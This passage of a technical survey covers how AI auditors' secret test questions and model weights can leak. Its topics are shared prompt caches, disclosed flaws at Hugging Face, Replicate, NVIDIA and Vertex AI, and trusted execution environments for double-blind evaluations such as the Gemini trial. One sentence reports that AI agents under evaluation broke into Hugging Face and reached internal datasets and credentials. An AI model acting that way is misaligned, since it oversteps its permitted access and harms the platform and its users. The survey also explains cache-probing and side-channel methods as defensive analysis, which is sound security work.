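The documentation of three large providers now rules out sharing between separate customers. OpenAI, Anthropic's *prompt caching* and Microsoft's *prompt caching* describe these limits:

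| Provider | Who can share a cache | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Members of one organization, with optional separation by key | Up to 24 hours; customers cannot clear entries themselves |
| Anthropic | Members of one workspace, or of one organization on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | 5 minutes by default or 1 hour at a higher price; use renews the 5 minutes |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Users of one subscription | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use; up to 24 hours with extended storage |

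A research group that moves from Anthropic's own service to Bedrock would lose the separation between its workspaces, even if its prompts stayed the same. Using a gateway also makes a large difference, because all three limits in the table depend on who the provider's customer is, and that may be the gateway.

Tests mostly agree with the providers' policies. Gu and colleagues found the documented cache separation for the OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested, and Fahey confirmed it for direct use of OpenAI. But Sun and colleagues found signs that one of three other, unnamed providers shared a cache between two teams even though no gateway was involved. They did not establish the cause.

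### What a match does not prove

The researchers in these studies controlled both the account that sent a text and the one that looked for it. They showed that certain services shared caches at certain times. Their method could not show whether anyone had used this sharing to spy on a customer. Showing that would require evidence from the provider's or gateway's records, such as one account sending thousands of slightly different versions of the same text.

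A match shows that some customer in the shared pool sent the text before the entry expired, but it does not identify which one. This may be harmless if the pool contains millions of people, but the sender may be obvious if it contains five people in one laboratory.

Failing to detect cache sharing is weaker evidence than detecting it. DeepSeek had a prompt cache during the 2024 audit, but its response times did not reveal the cache. The researchers had to use the reported token counts to confirm that each user had a separate cache. A request can also miss a shared cache if it goes to another server or the entry has expired.

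None of these teams tested NDIF. Prompt caching is less useful to a service that returns activations, because caching skips the calculation that produces the activations for the opening of the prompt. Researchers who also use such a service for ordinary answers should still ask whether it has a cache and who shares it.

### An auditor whose questions share an opening

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 secret test questions, each preceded by the same 1,500 tokens of instructions. If the instructions are also secret, they protect the questions, because another customer would have to match the whole opening of the prompt before the cache revealed anything, and nobody can guess hundreds of tokens.

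If the auditor has published the instructions, perhaps with a few sample questions, they make an attack easier. The known opening is long enough for the service to store, and the attacker has only the question left to guess. Wu and colleagues recovered nearly everything in a similar laboratory test with a known template. Questions that differ only in the name of a chemical would be especially easy to confirm from a list. If the service saves the opening separately, an attacker could learn that an audit was under way without guessing a question.

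The auditor can avoid most of this by using a direct account with a provider that separates its customers, or by using their own key with a gateway. A separate workspace or cache key would also hide the questions from colleagues. None of these measures hides the questions from the provider.

A private cache costs this auditor almost nothing extra, because nobody else sends the secret instructions and so there is no other customer's cached copy to reuse. At OpenAI's usual rates, caching the opening of the prompt once and reusing it 999 times costs about a tenth as much as processing it every time, and the auditor gets that saving with a private cache.

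The auditor can keep the questions out of the cache. By default, OpenAI's newer models save everything up to the end of the latest message, including the question. Customers can choose to save only the part before a point they mark, so the auditor could mark the end of the instructions. Anthropic also lets customers choose where the saved part ends.

On a service without such options, the auditor could start every prompt with the same secret random string, which works like a salt, but the model would read the string as part of the prompt. When Sun and colleagues added two kinds of marker to simple tasks on local models, the number of correct answers fell from 100 out of 100 to 79 with one kind and 85 with the other. A small trial with a closed model showed no such harm, but an auditor would still have to check that the string did not change the behaviour under test.

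## Incidents and disclosed flaws on shared AI platforms

The teams that timed GPUs and prompt caches controlled both the victim and the attacker, so their results show that such attacks are possible but not whether they have happened to real users. Reports from companies that run or inspect shared AI platforms are closer to everyday practice. Most describe flaws that security researchers found and reported to the platform. They show how far an attacker could have got, often with little information about whether anyone tried. A smaller number describe incidents in which data reached someone who should not have had it.

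### Uploaded models that run code

Hugging Face lets customers upload a model and run it on the company's servers. Many people save models in a Python format called pickle, which can hold instructions as well as numbers. A server that loads a pickle file may run any code the file's author put in it. In April 2024, the cloud security company Wiz reported that its researchers had run their own code on Hugging Face's shared service by uploading a model saved in this format.

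The model ran in a container, isolated from other programs on the server, which should have limited the harm. But a common default setting let code in the container obtain credentials meant for the server itself. The researchers could use these to see what else was running in the cluster and collect more keys.

Wiz said that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models this way. The Information reported that the researchers could read and edit them. Wiz's own account describes the keys and what they made possible, but doesn't say that the researchers opened any customer's model.

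Wiz found a second flaw in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small AI applications. The finished applications ran in a well-isolated environment, but the software that built them did not, and it could reach an internal store that also held other customers' applications. Someone with access to the store could have copied or replaced those applications. A malicious replacement could have recorded everything its users typed.

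Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues, and neither it nor Wiz reported that anyone else had used the flaws. Hugging Face also tightened the isolation between the areas where models run. It recommends a safer format called Safetensors but has continued to accept pickle files because so many people use them. It scans these files and puts warnings on suspicious ones. When Wiz ran its tests, the service would still run a model that the scanner had marked as dangerous, so security depended entirely on the isolation.

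NDIF's users normally choose from models the service has already loaded, so they have less opportunity to supply a harmful model file, but they can send Python code. If that code escaped its restrictions, the damage would depend on which credentials and internal services it could reach, as it did at Hugging Face.

### One queue for every customer

Replicate also runs models that customers upload. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers ran their own code in a container there. The container had few permissions and could not contact the software that manages the cluster, but it shared a network with another container that had an open, unencrypted connection to a central queue. Although the queue required a password, the other container had already logged in, and the researchers were able to use its connection.

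The queue held requests from many customers. Each entry contained the prompt, the model's identity and some information about the user. The researchers tested the flaw on a second account of their own. They obtained the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer before the user received it.

The leak would have been very serious for an auditor, because an attacker could have read the test questions in plain text, without reconstructing them from activations, and could also have falsified the audit's results. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024 and says that Replicate fixed it promptly and that no customer data was compromised.

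Reserving a whole GPU would probably not have helped, because the leak was in the queue. NDIF also has a queue and a server that stores results, so researchers should ask who can read the queue and the stored results, as well as how the service separates experiments on the model. According to TechTarget, Wiz later published research on similar issues in SAP AI Core, a service from the large, long-established German software company SAP.

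### NVIDIA's container software

On NVIDIA hardware, containers get access to the server's GPUs through a program called the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Parts of the toolkit run outside the container with administrator privileges, so a flaw in them can let a program inside a container take over the whole server. An attacker could then reach the data of every other customer on that machine.

Wiz found two such flaws. In CVE-2024-0132, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, so an attacker could change it in between. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), a government alert, warned that an attacker could access the server's files. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* reported that the toolkit's default configuration was vulnerable.

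CVE-2025-23266 had a different cause. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a privileged part of the toolkit accepted settings from the container it was supposed to confine. NVIDIA received the report on 17 May 2025 and published its security bulletin 59 days later, after which each operator had to install the update.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), a July 2026 entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another flaw in the toolkit. Like the 2024 flaw, it involves a gap between checking something and using it. The entry lists code execution, greater privileges and data tampering as possible results, but does not specifically mention container escape.

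Three sources looked for signs that the flaws had been misused. Vulcan Cyber, a security company, covered the 2024 flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the official record of the 2025 flaw, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* tracks the newest flaw.

| Flaw | Severity out of 10 | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in | Signs of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
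| CVE-2024-0132 | 9 | 1.16.1 and earlier | 1.16.2 | No evidence when Vulcan Cyber wrote |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9 | 1.17.7 and earlier | 1.17.8 | None in CISA's assessment of 18 July 2025 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 8.5 | 1.19.0 and earlier | 1.19.1 | No reports found by OffSeq as of 13 November 2026 |

The last column offers limited reassurance. CISA made its assessment only a day after Wiz published its findings, when attackers had had little time to act on them. OffSeq warns that missing evidence "is not evidence of safety". Its page listed no fixed version in November, although Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists the fix in version 1.19.1. An operator who checked only OffSeq could easily have missed the update.

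The risk is greatest on shared GPU servers where customers run their own containers. A group whose members all trust one another is still at some risk, because one of them could download a malicious container from a public source. Wiz says containers should never be the only barrier between customers and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine.

### Virtual machines and MIG

A virtual machine has its own operating system, while containers on a server share one. This makes a virtual machine harder, but not impossible, to escape from. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported a flaw in the Linux kernel that let a program in a virtual machine read memory belonging to the physical server.

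The flaw was exploitable in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a web application host. Running code on the server, a more serious failure, worked only in laboratory tests. Vercel's sandboxes are not a GPU research service, but most GPU servers also run Linux, so a host with a similar setup could have had the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues found readable copies of prompts in main memory, so a flaw that exposes that memory could reveal them without touching the GPU.

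MIG has also had a software fault, separate from the timing leak that Gu and colleagues found. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-24197*, NVIDIA's Linux driver used an insecure default when setting up the memory paths for MIG instances. This could corrupt data or make the system hang while someone was changing the partitions. Unlike a hang, corrupted activations could spoil an experiment without anyone noticing.

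### A model delivered to the wrong owner

Developers also take a risk when they upload a confidential model to a host. *Pickle in the Middle*, by researchers in Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in the software that customers use to send models to Vertex AI, Google's service for training and hosting them.

The software first copied the model to an online storage area called a bucket. Unless the customer chose a bucket, the software generated a name from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not whether the customer owned it, so the model could end up in a stranger's bucket. The stranger could keep a copy and substitute a harmful version, which would run the stranger's code when the customer deployed the model.

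In Unit 42's tests, this code could read other models in the same Google-managed project, including one complete model with its trained weights. It could also list the customer's datasets. The attacker needed no access to the customer's account, only the project ID, which is often public. The flaw did not affect customers who had chosen their own bucket or already had a default bucket in that region.

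Copying a large model's weights through a covert channel would take decades or longer, but with the Vertex AI flaw, the customer's own software would have sent them to an attacker in a single upload. GPU protections would not have prevented this, because the model had not yet been loaded onto a GPU.

Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google made the bucket names unpredictable on 31 March and added the missing ownership check on 15 April. Unit 42 does not report any real victims. Its researchers used a language model to search the code, and say that analysis that once took days is now much faster. Attackers can presumably save time in the same way.

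### Data that did reach other people

The clearest case of accidental exposure occurred in March 2023, when some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source program that OpenAI used to fetch stored user information. That information was in an ordinary cache of account data, separate from the KV cache.

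OpenAI's server kept a pool of connections to the store and used each one for many requests. Replies normally came back in the same order as the requests. But if the server cancelled a request after sending it, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next request. This usually caused an error, but occasionally the leftover reply was of the type the next request expected, so the server accepted it and showed one user's information to another. On 20 March, a change to OpenAI's server caused a surge in cancelled requests, which made the mix-up more common.

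Besides the titles, the bug may have shown users the first message of someone else's new conversation. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's payment details had reached another user.

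OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and helped fix redis-py. It also added checks that stored data belongs to the user requesting it. The Vertex AI software and the llama.cpp feature that let one client load another's saved conversation lacked a similar check. All three programs checked that something existed, or was of the right type, without checking whose it was.

OpenAI's service has changed a great deal since the 2023 bug, but the bug still matters to auditors because it could expose data without an attack. If an auditor had opened a conversation with a secret test question, a stranger using the website normally could have seen it.

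In June 2024, Hugging Face detected suspicious activity in Spaces and had to reset keys and access tokens, TechTarget reported. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face and reached internal datasets and service credentials. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, examines the causes of the July 2026 incident.

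### Has anyone stolen data through a GPU side channel?

None of these flaws or incidents, and none of the timing experiments, involved a confirmed theft through a GPU side channel. The timing experiments and LeftoverLocals were both demonstrations by researchers, and LeftoverLocals read leftover data directly rather than through a side channel.

This is weak evidence that such thefts have never happened, because these cases are not a systematic survey of attacks on AI platforms. Many come from security companies, which mostly publish the kinds of flaw they specialise in finding. Platforms may also keep an incident private if they have no duty to report it.

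A timing attack would be hard to detect because the attacker's program doesn't need to open a forbidden file or use a stolen password. The victim might see a slowdown, but a busy server could easily cause one as small as SparLeak's. Even if an operator noticed an unusual program, the records would probably not show what information it had obtained.

A break-in usually leaves much more evidence than a side-channel theft. Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI compared several sources of data to identify the people affected by its 2023 bug. The public record contains more break-ins and software faults than side-channel thefts partly because they are easier to discover.

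Wiz argues that ordinary infrastructure flaws are the most immediate risk to AI applications. It has an interest in this conclusion because it sells products that look for such flaws. But the argument is plausible even without the public record, because these flaws can expose complete files and readable prompts, while a timing attack takes more preparation and usually yields less.

### The access an attacker needs

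| Fault or method | What the other person needed | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bug | An ordinary account and luck | Chat titles, some payment details, possibly a first message |
| Hugging Face and Replicate flaws | An account that could upload a model | Private models at Hugging Face; prompts and answers at Replicate |
| Container escapes of 2024 and 2025 | A container on the same server | Potentially any customer's data on that server |
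| Vertex AI flaw | The customer's project ID | The uploaded model, and possibly others in the project |
| Timing another user's GPU work | A program on the same GPU or server while the model runs, and usually examples from a similar model | Lengths, settings or topics, and most of an answer in one study |
| Timing a prompt cache | An account that shares the cache, and a good guess at the text | Whether someone recently sent that text |

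The flaws at Hugging Face and Replicate put customers at risk even if they never shared a GPU with the attacker. For a timing attack, the attacker has to be on the victim's machine while the victim's job is running, which is difficult in a large cloud where the operator decides where each job runs but easier in a small laboratory with one or two GPU servers.

A container escape and a GPU timing attack both require the attacker to be allowed to run a program on the victim's server. Reserving the server for one research group removes most of the opportunity for both. If the operator relies on containers to separate unrelated users, making the GPU more resistant to timing attacks won't help much, because a new flaw in the container software could still expose everything.

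An update can remove a software fault completely. Google closed the Vertex AI flaw in under six weeks. Timing side channels tend to last longer because they come from the way the hardware shares work, and NVIDIA considers them hard to remove. Side channels may therefore account for a larger share of the remaining risk on a server that receives every update promptly.

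## Trials of hardware that hides the model and the test from each other

Reserving a server keeps an auditor's test questions from other customers, but not from the company that runs the server. This matters most when that company also developed the model under test. The company could protect the questions by giving the auditor a copy of the model, but that would expose the weights. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to hide the weights from the auditor and the questions from the company while both are on the same machine. Several groups have tried it for AI evaluations, including an August 2026 test of a confidential Google model.

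### How confidential computing works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is usually a virtual machine that the processor protects from everything else on the server. Intel's server processors support TEEs through a feature called TDX, AMD's do so through SEV-SNP, and Amazon's cloud has a system called AWS Nitro Enclaves. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Google test, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

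A confidential job then goes through four stages:

1. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory. It creates a new key when the TEE starts and destroys it when the TEE stops. No software on the server can read the key, including the cloud company's own.
2. The chip produces an attestation. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash of it, which changes if the software does. The chip signs these hashes, and each user compares them with the hashes of software they have approved. A fresh random number in each request prevents anyone from passing off an old statement as a new one.
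3. The users release their keys. An auditor can encrypt the test questions so that only the attested TEE can decrypt them. Alternatively, a key-management service can release a decryption key only to a TEE with the right hashes, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes.
4. The software controls what leaves. Encrypted memory doesn't prevent an approved program from sending secrets out itself. *C8s* (2026), a design for running many confidential programs together, therefore allows only encrypted traffic to verified destinations.

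A matching hash proves that the software is the expected version, but users also need to know what that version does. Ideally, its developers publish the source code and build it in a way that always produces an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and check that the hash matches.

The GPU needs its own protection because it is a separate device. On an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode, a TEE on the main processor encrypts the data again before sending it to the GPU. The GPU decrypts the data in its private memory, where other programs on the server cannot reach it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a GPU used this way must also disable its debugging tools and performance counters, which could reveal what it is doing.

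### Which leaks it prevents

Confidential computing works best against residual data. Prompts left in main memory stay encrypted, and nobody can read them once the processor has destroyed the key. However, if many users share one service inside a single TEE, their data is under the same key. Only the service's software keeps their data separate, and it can have the same bugs as any other serving program.

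A TEE also limits the damage from faults outside it. If Replicate's customers had encrypted their prompts for a TEE, an intruder in its shared queue would have found only ciphertext. An attacker who escaped from a container and took over the server would face the same obstacle as a dishonest operator. A fault in the software inside the TEE could still expose everything.

Confidential computing leaves most side channels in place. Song and colleagues learned about a model on another GPU from delays in reading their own memory, and they would see similar delays if the other user's data were encrypted. NVIDIA recommended confidential computing against the timing attack on time-sliced GPUs, but it probably helps there because the user no longer shares the GPU with a stranger.

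### Hiding the questions and the model together

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, wrote a paper with Anthropic that sets out design principles for services that run AI models. The two companies treat hiding the data and hiding the model as separate goals, because a system can achieve one without the other.

To protect the data, its owner should be able to confirm that the program in the TEE is the model service and that it does not log or copy the data. Otherwise, the owner has to trust the company that supplied the model. To protect the model, the system must make the weights available only to software that the developer has authorised, and must resist attempts to reconstruct the model from outside.

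These goals conflict when a developer and an auditor use the same TEE. The auditor wants to read the code that will handle the questions, but that code may reveal the model's architecture, which the developer wants to hide. The auditor may also have grading code to keep secret. Much of the work in the Google test dealt with this conflict.

Cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, which would remove the need to trust special hardware, but they are still too slow for large models. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) put the slowdown at a factor of 100 to 10,000, so a one-minute job would take between 100 minutes and about a week.

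### Attestable Audits

*TRUCE* (2024), a paper on keeping test questions out of training data, described encrypting a model and a benchmark for the same TEE. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working version and measured its cost.

In their protocol, the developer uploads encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads encrypted questions and test code. The TEE runs the test in an isolated sandbox that keeps either side's code from interfering with the rest of the system. It releases one overall result and a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. People who later use the model through a similar TEE can check that it is the version the auditor tested. This check would catch a developer who gives auditors a safer model than the one it sells.

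The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B in an AWS Nitro Enclave. Nitro could not use a GPU, so the researchers reduced the weights to 4-bit precision and ran the model on the main processor. They sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four processor cores with a TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
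| Four processor cores without a TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| One L40S GPU without a TEE, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The TEE slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a server with twice as many cores. Running the model without a GPU raised the cost far more. The paper's introduction gives the cost of the version with the TEE as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure is for a processor without a TEE. Based on the paper's table, the version with the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. It would take 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU.

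The TEE had little to do with the model's lower accuracy, which was about the same on an ordinary processor. The researchers attribute it to the reduced precision and a difference in how much text the model could take in.

Llama's weights are public, so no developer had to risk exposing secret weights in this trial. Users also had to trust Amazon both as the designer of the protective hardware and as the operator of the servers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from several makers, so that people can choose which result to believe. But each additional system would also hold the weights and the test questions, and a flaw in any of them could expose both.

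### The double-blind test of Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. They tested GPT-2, a public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset, using an H100 in confidential mode. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the trial as a rehearsal in which each side could approve or refuse every computation.

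In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small and fast. AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

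The model ran in Google's cloud on a virtual machine with Intel TDX protection and a single 80 GB H100. OpenMined's PySyft managed the exchange. One party starts the TEE and can shut it down, but has no other special powers. Each party checks the attestation and uploads its code and secret material. Nothing runs until both have approved the code, and they decide beforehand who receives the results.

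The parties planned to use an "allow-list" to approve code they could not fully read. A developer may black out parts of its code if a checking program confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on the list. The list would allow adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. An auditor could then be fairly confident that the hidden code would not send the test questions elsewhere, without learning how the model works. The same method can hide parts of an auditor's grading code from the developer.

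The evaluators could send prompts and read the model's answers but did not see its weights (black-box access). AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers from their evaluation. Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but nobody published a safety score.

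The technical report gives outsiders little evidence for judging how well the system performed. Trask and colleagues do not give the number of prompts or the running time. The slowdown they cite, less than 5%, comes from NVIDIA's measurements in 2023, not from this trial. They also report no attempt by an independent team to extract the prompts or the weights. Half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. The trial is good evidence that two organisations can agree on such a procedure and carry it out, but it did not test whether the system keeps the prompts and weights secret.

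### How much the evaluators had to trust Google

A TEE is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. AVERI had less protection than this suggests, because Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer. Google was not supposed to see the questions, but it had physical control of the server that held them.

Trask and colleagues report three further weaknesses. First, Google's software for running Gemini contained proprietary functions that would have been too hard to replace for this project, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted", which AVERI knew and accepted. Second, the operating system's source code is public, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy because the process uses private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

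Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical details support the weaker claim that Google could have seen the prompts only by defeating or misusing protections it had agreed to, perhaps through code that AVERI could not inspect. An evaluator might reasonably trust a large company not to do this, but it would still be relying on the company whose model it is testing.

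The trial's setup offers much stronger protection against accidents. When an evaluator uses a developer's ordinary service, the questions arrive as readable text and may end up in a log that later becomes training data. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce this risk, but mistakes can still happen. In the TEE, the questions never enter the developer's ordinary systems, so an employee would have to do something unusual to collect them.

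A cloud run by another company would separate the roles again, if the developer were willing to put its encrypted weights there. Adding a company could make the trial slower to arrange, since Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs. It would be easier to let the evaluator or an independent service verify the attestation.

### Looking inside a model in a TEE

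An auditor who needs activations has to get more out of the TEE than the model's answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, supplements the usual protections with a standard interface that gives the auditor selected signals from inside the model without revealing its raw weights. It also adds an export control system that limits how much an auditor could learn about the weights from everything that leaves the TEE.

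The proposal describes the underlying confidential computing as ready for use, but the interface as "a concrete design that requires implementation and empirical validation". It also proposes three ways to divide trust between the parties and recommends a pilot facility.

A separate project has built some of what such an interface would need. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in a TEE with eight H200 GPUs. It copied activations while the model ran, using vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Both work for Tinfoil, which provided the confidential computing service and has an interest in showing that it works.

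McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain also demonstrated the access controls it had described in an earlier paper. That paper's design covers changing activations, tracking which experts process each token and computing gradients, but the published measurements cover only copying activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma do not mention a developer supplying a secret model, so the test shows that the software works at this size, but not that a leading company would accept the arrangement.

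Pour Demain's trial was still a considerable advance in scale. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that confidential computing did not support using several GPUs together, and a year later Pour Demain used eight. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that current systems are typically unsuitable for models whose weights take up several terabytes. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many confidential servers as their next goal.

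### The cost of copying activations

McCann-Sayles and Verma break down the time that one test took under different settings:

| Setting | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Slowdown from the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% |
| Recorded instructions turned off | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
| Activation copying | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% |

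These times appear to come from a different model, because GLM-5.1 has its own percentages. For that model, the TEE added 6.7% overhead to ordinary serving and 33.4% to serving with activation copying.

The larger slowdown comes from how the main processor sends instructions to the GPU. The GPU needs hundreds of instructions to generate one token. The serving program vLLM normally records them once, and the GPU replays the recording for each new token. A replay skips the extra code that copies activations, so the tool turns recording off and the processor sends the instructions individually. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), each instruction crosses an encrypted connection, and the small delays add up. The GPU's own calculations run at nearly full speed.

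Turning off recording slows an auditor down much more than encryption does. In the test, copying activations took 3.5 times as long as ordinary serving without a TEE, and 4.9 times as long when the copying was done inside one. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning recording off only for the layers a researcher wants to study, which should reduce both slowdowns, but nobody had built this when they wrote.

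### Fixed software and exploratory research

Attestation works best when the software stays the same, but interpretability researchers usually look at a result, write new code and try again. Each new version would have a new hash and need new approval. Alternatively, the approved software could accept new code while running, but that would make the attestation less informative.

*INTCC* (2026) calls TEEs in their current form "inherently incompatible" with interactive work. One widely used system for confidential programs turns off interactive tools in production, because a user who can type commands into a running program can change what it does after everyone has checked it. *INTCC* proposes a framework that would let people run commands inside a TEE while limiting and recording what they do.

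NDIF, by contrast, lets its users write ordinary Python, which suits researchers who do not yet know what they are looking for. A TEE is better suited to an audit if the auditor can say beforehand which activations to collect and what to calculate from them. A developer would also find a short list of fixed measurements easier to approve.

The developer and the auditor could still disagree about who may inspect the exports. The developer wants to check that the exported data does not reveal too much about its weights. But because the developer has the weights, its staff could probably recover the auditor's secret questions from the activations. They would need a jointly approved automatic check inside the TEE, or a rule that only small summaries may leave it.

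The gap between what is possible and what is available extends beyond activations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to an "implementation gap" in secure auditing infrastructure generally.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD server processors. They placed a device on the connection between a server's processor and its memory and observed the encrypted data passing through. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), current TEEs produce the same encrypted output whenever the same data is stored at the same address. An observer can therefore notice repeated values without the encryption key.

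The researchers used this weakness to recover secret keys, including one that Intel TDX relies on to prove that a machine is genuine. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look like a TEE, and an auditor would send it the questions. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA GPUs, because that attestation depends on a TEE on the main processor. The Gemini trial used an Intel TEE with an NVIDIA GPU.

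Intel and AMD responded that their products do not aim to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. The researchers recommended software changes, but The Hacker News (2025) reported that these would probably be expensive. It also found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. A full solution would require new encryption hardware in the processor, but *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for this. Intel once sold a version that resisted such attacks but discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

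The attack requires attaching a device to the server's memory, which the data centre's owner can do but a customer renting part of the server over the internet cannot. It is therefore a minor concern for a researcher worried about other customers, and a much more serious one for an auditor who wants to hide test questions from a developer that runs its own servers.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that strongly recommends confidential computing for models dangerous enough to attract the most capable attackers. RAND's condition is that the trusted execution environment must protect against physical attacks. Intel's and AMD's replies suggest that their processors alone do not meet this condition. Participants at the AViD workshop discussed locked enclosures that would prevent tampering or at least record it. For an audit, someone other than the developer would have to install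 and check the enclosure.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processor, without physical access. An auditor should therefore check which processor produced an attestation, and reject the attestation if researchers have already extracted secrets from that generation.

### Timing inside a protected machine

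A program's memory use and processor time can vary with its data even when the data is encrypted. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites five studies of timing, cache or power leaks on Intel TDX alone. Forough and colleagues list such leaks from language models as an open problem for confidential computing.

The operator can make these measurements more easily than another customer can, because it controls when programs run, knows when a job starts and can measure the server's electricity use. Turning off the GPU's performance counters removes some of the most precise information, but not the total time or power consumption.

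Nobody reported trying to learn AVERI's questions this way. Judging by earlier experiments on ordinary GPUs, an operator could probably at least estimate the length of answers. Running many questions together should make this harder here too, as should padding every question and answer to the same length, although padding would waste computing time.

### What the results give away

Some information has to leave the TEE for the test to be useful. If a model passes or fails each of 1,000 questions, its total score has only 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits of information. Separate results for each question contain up to 1,000 bits, and the full answers would often reveal what the questions were about. The system that Schnabl and colleagues built releases only one overall result, which keeps this kind of leak small. AVERI's staff needed the full answers for grading, but AVERI kept those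 answers from Google.

It is harder to measure how much a written report reveals about a secret test. If an auditor tells a developer that a model gave dangerous advice about one type of chemical, the developer can fix the problem but also learns that the test covers that type of chemical. A more useful report probably reveals more about the questions, so the auditor may need to replace some of them before testing the model again.

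The setup can also reveal an upper limit on the size of the model's weights, and McCann-Sayles and Verma note that a developer may consider even their size highly sensitive. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, so readers of the technical report can infer that its weights probably take up less than 80 GB.

Repeated tests are a problem even if each test returns only a single number. Trask and colleagues mention a leading laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published the best result. A developer could do the same with a sealed test, picking the version that happened to suit the questions without seeing them. To prevent this, the auditor would have to limit the number of scored runs or publish all of them.

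## Expert risk assessments and the choice of where to host

Researchers have tested shared GPUs, commercial services and TEEs, but have not published a test of a shared research service that hosts a confidential model. An auditor choosing where to work therefore has to rely partly on expert judgement. Most of the experts focused on how a developer can give outsiders access without losing control of the model, and paid less attention to the risks to those outsiders.

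### RUSI's ratings

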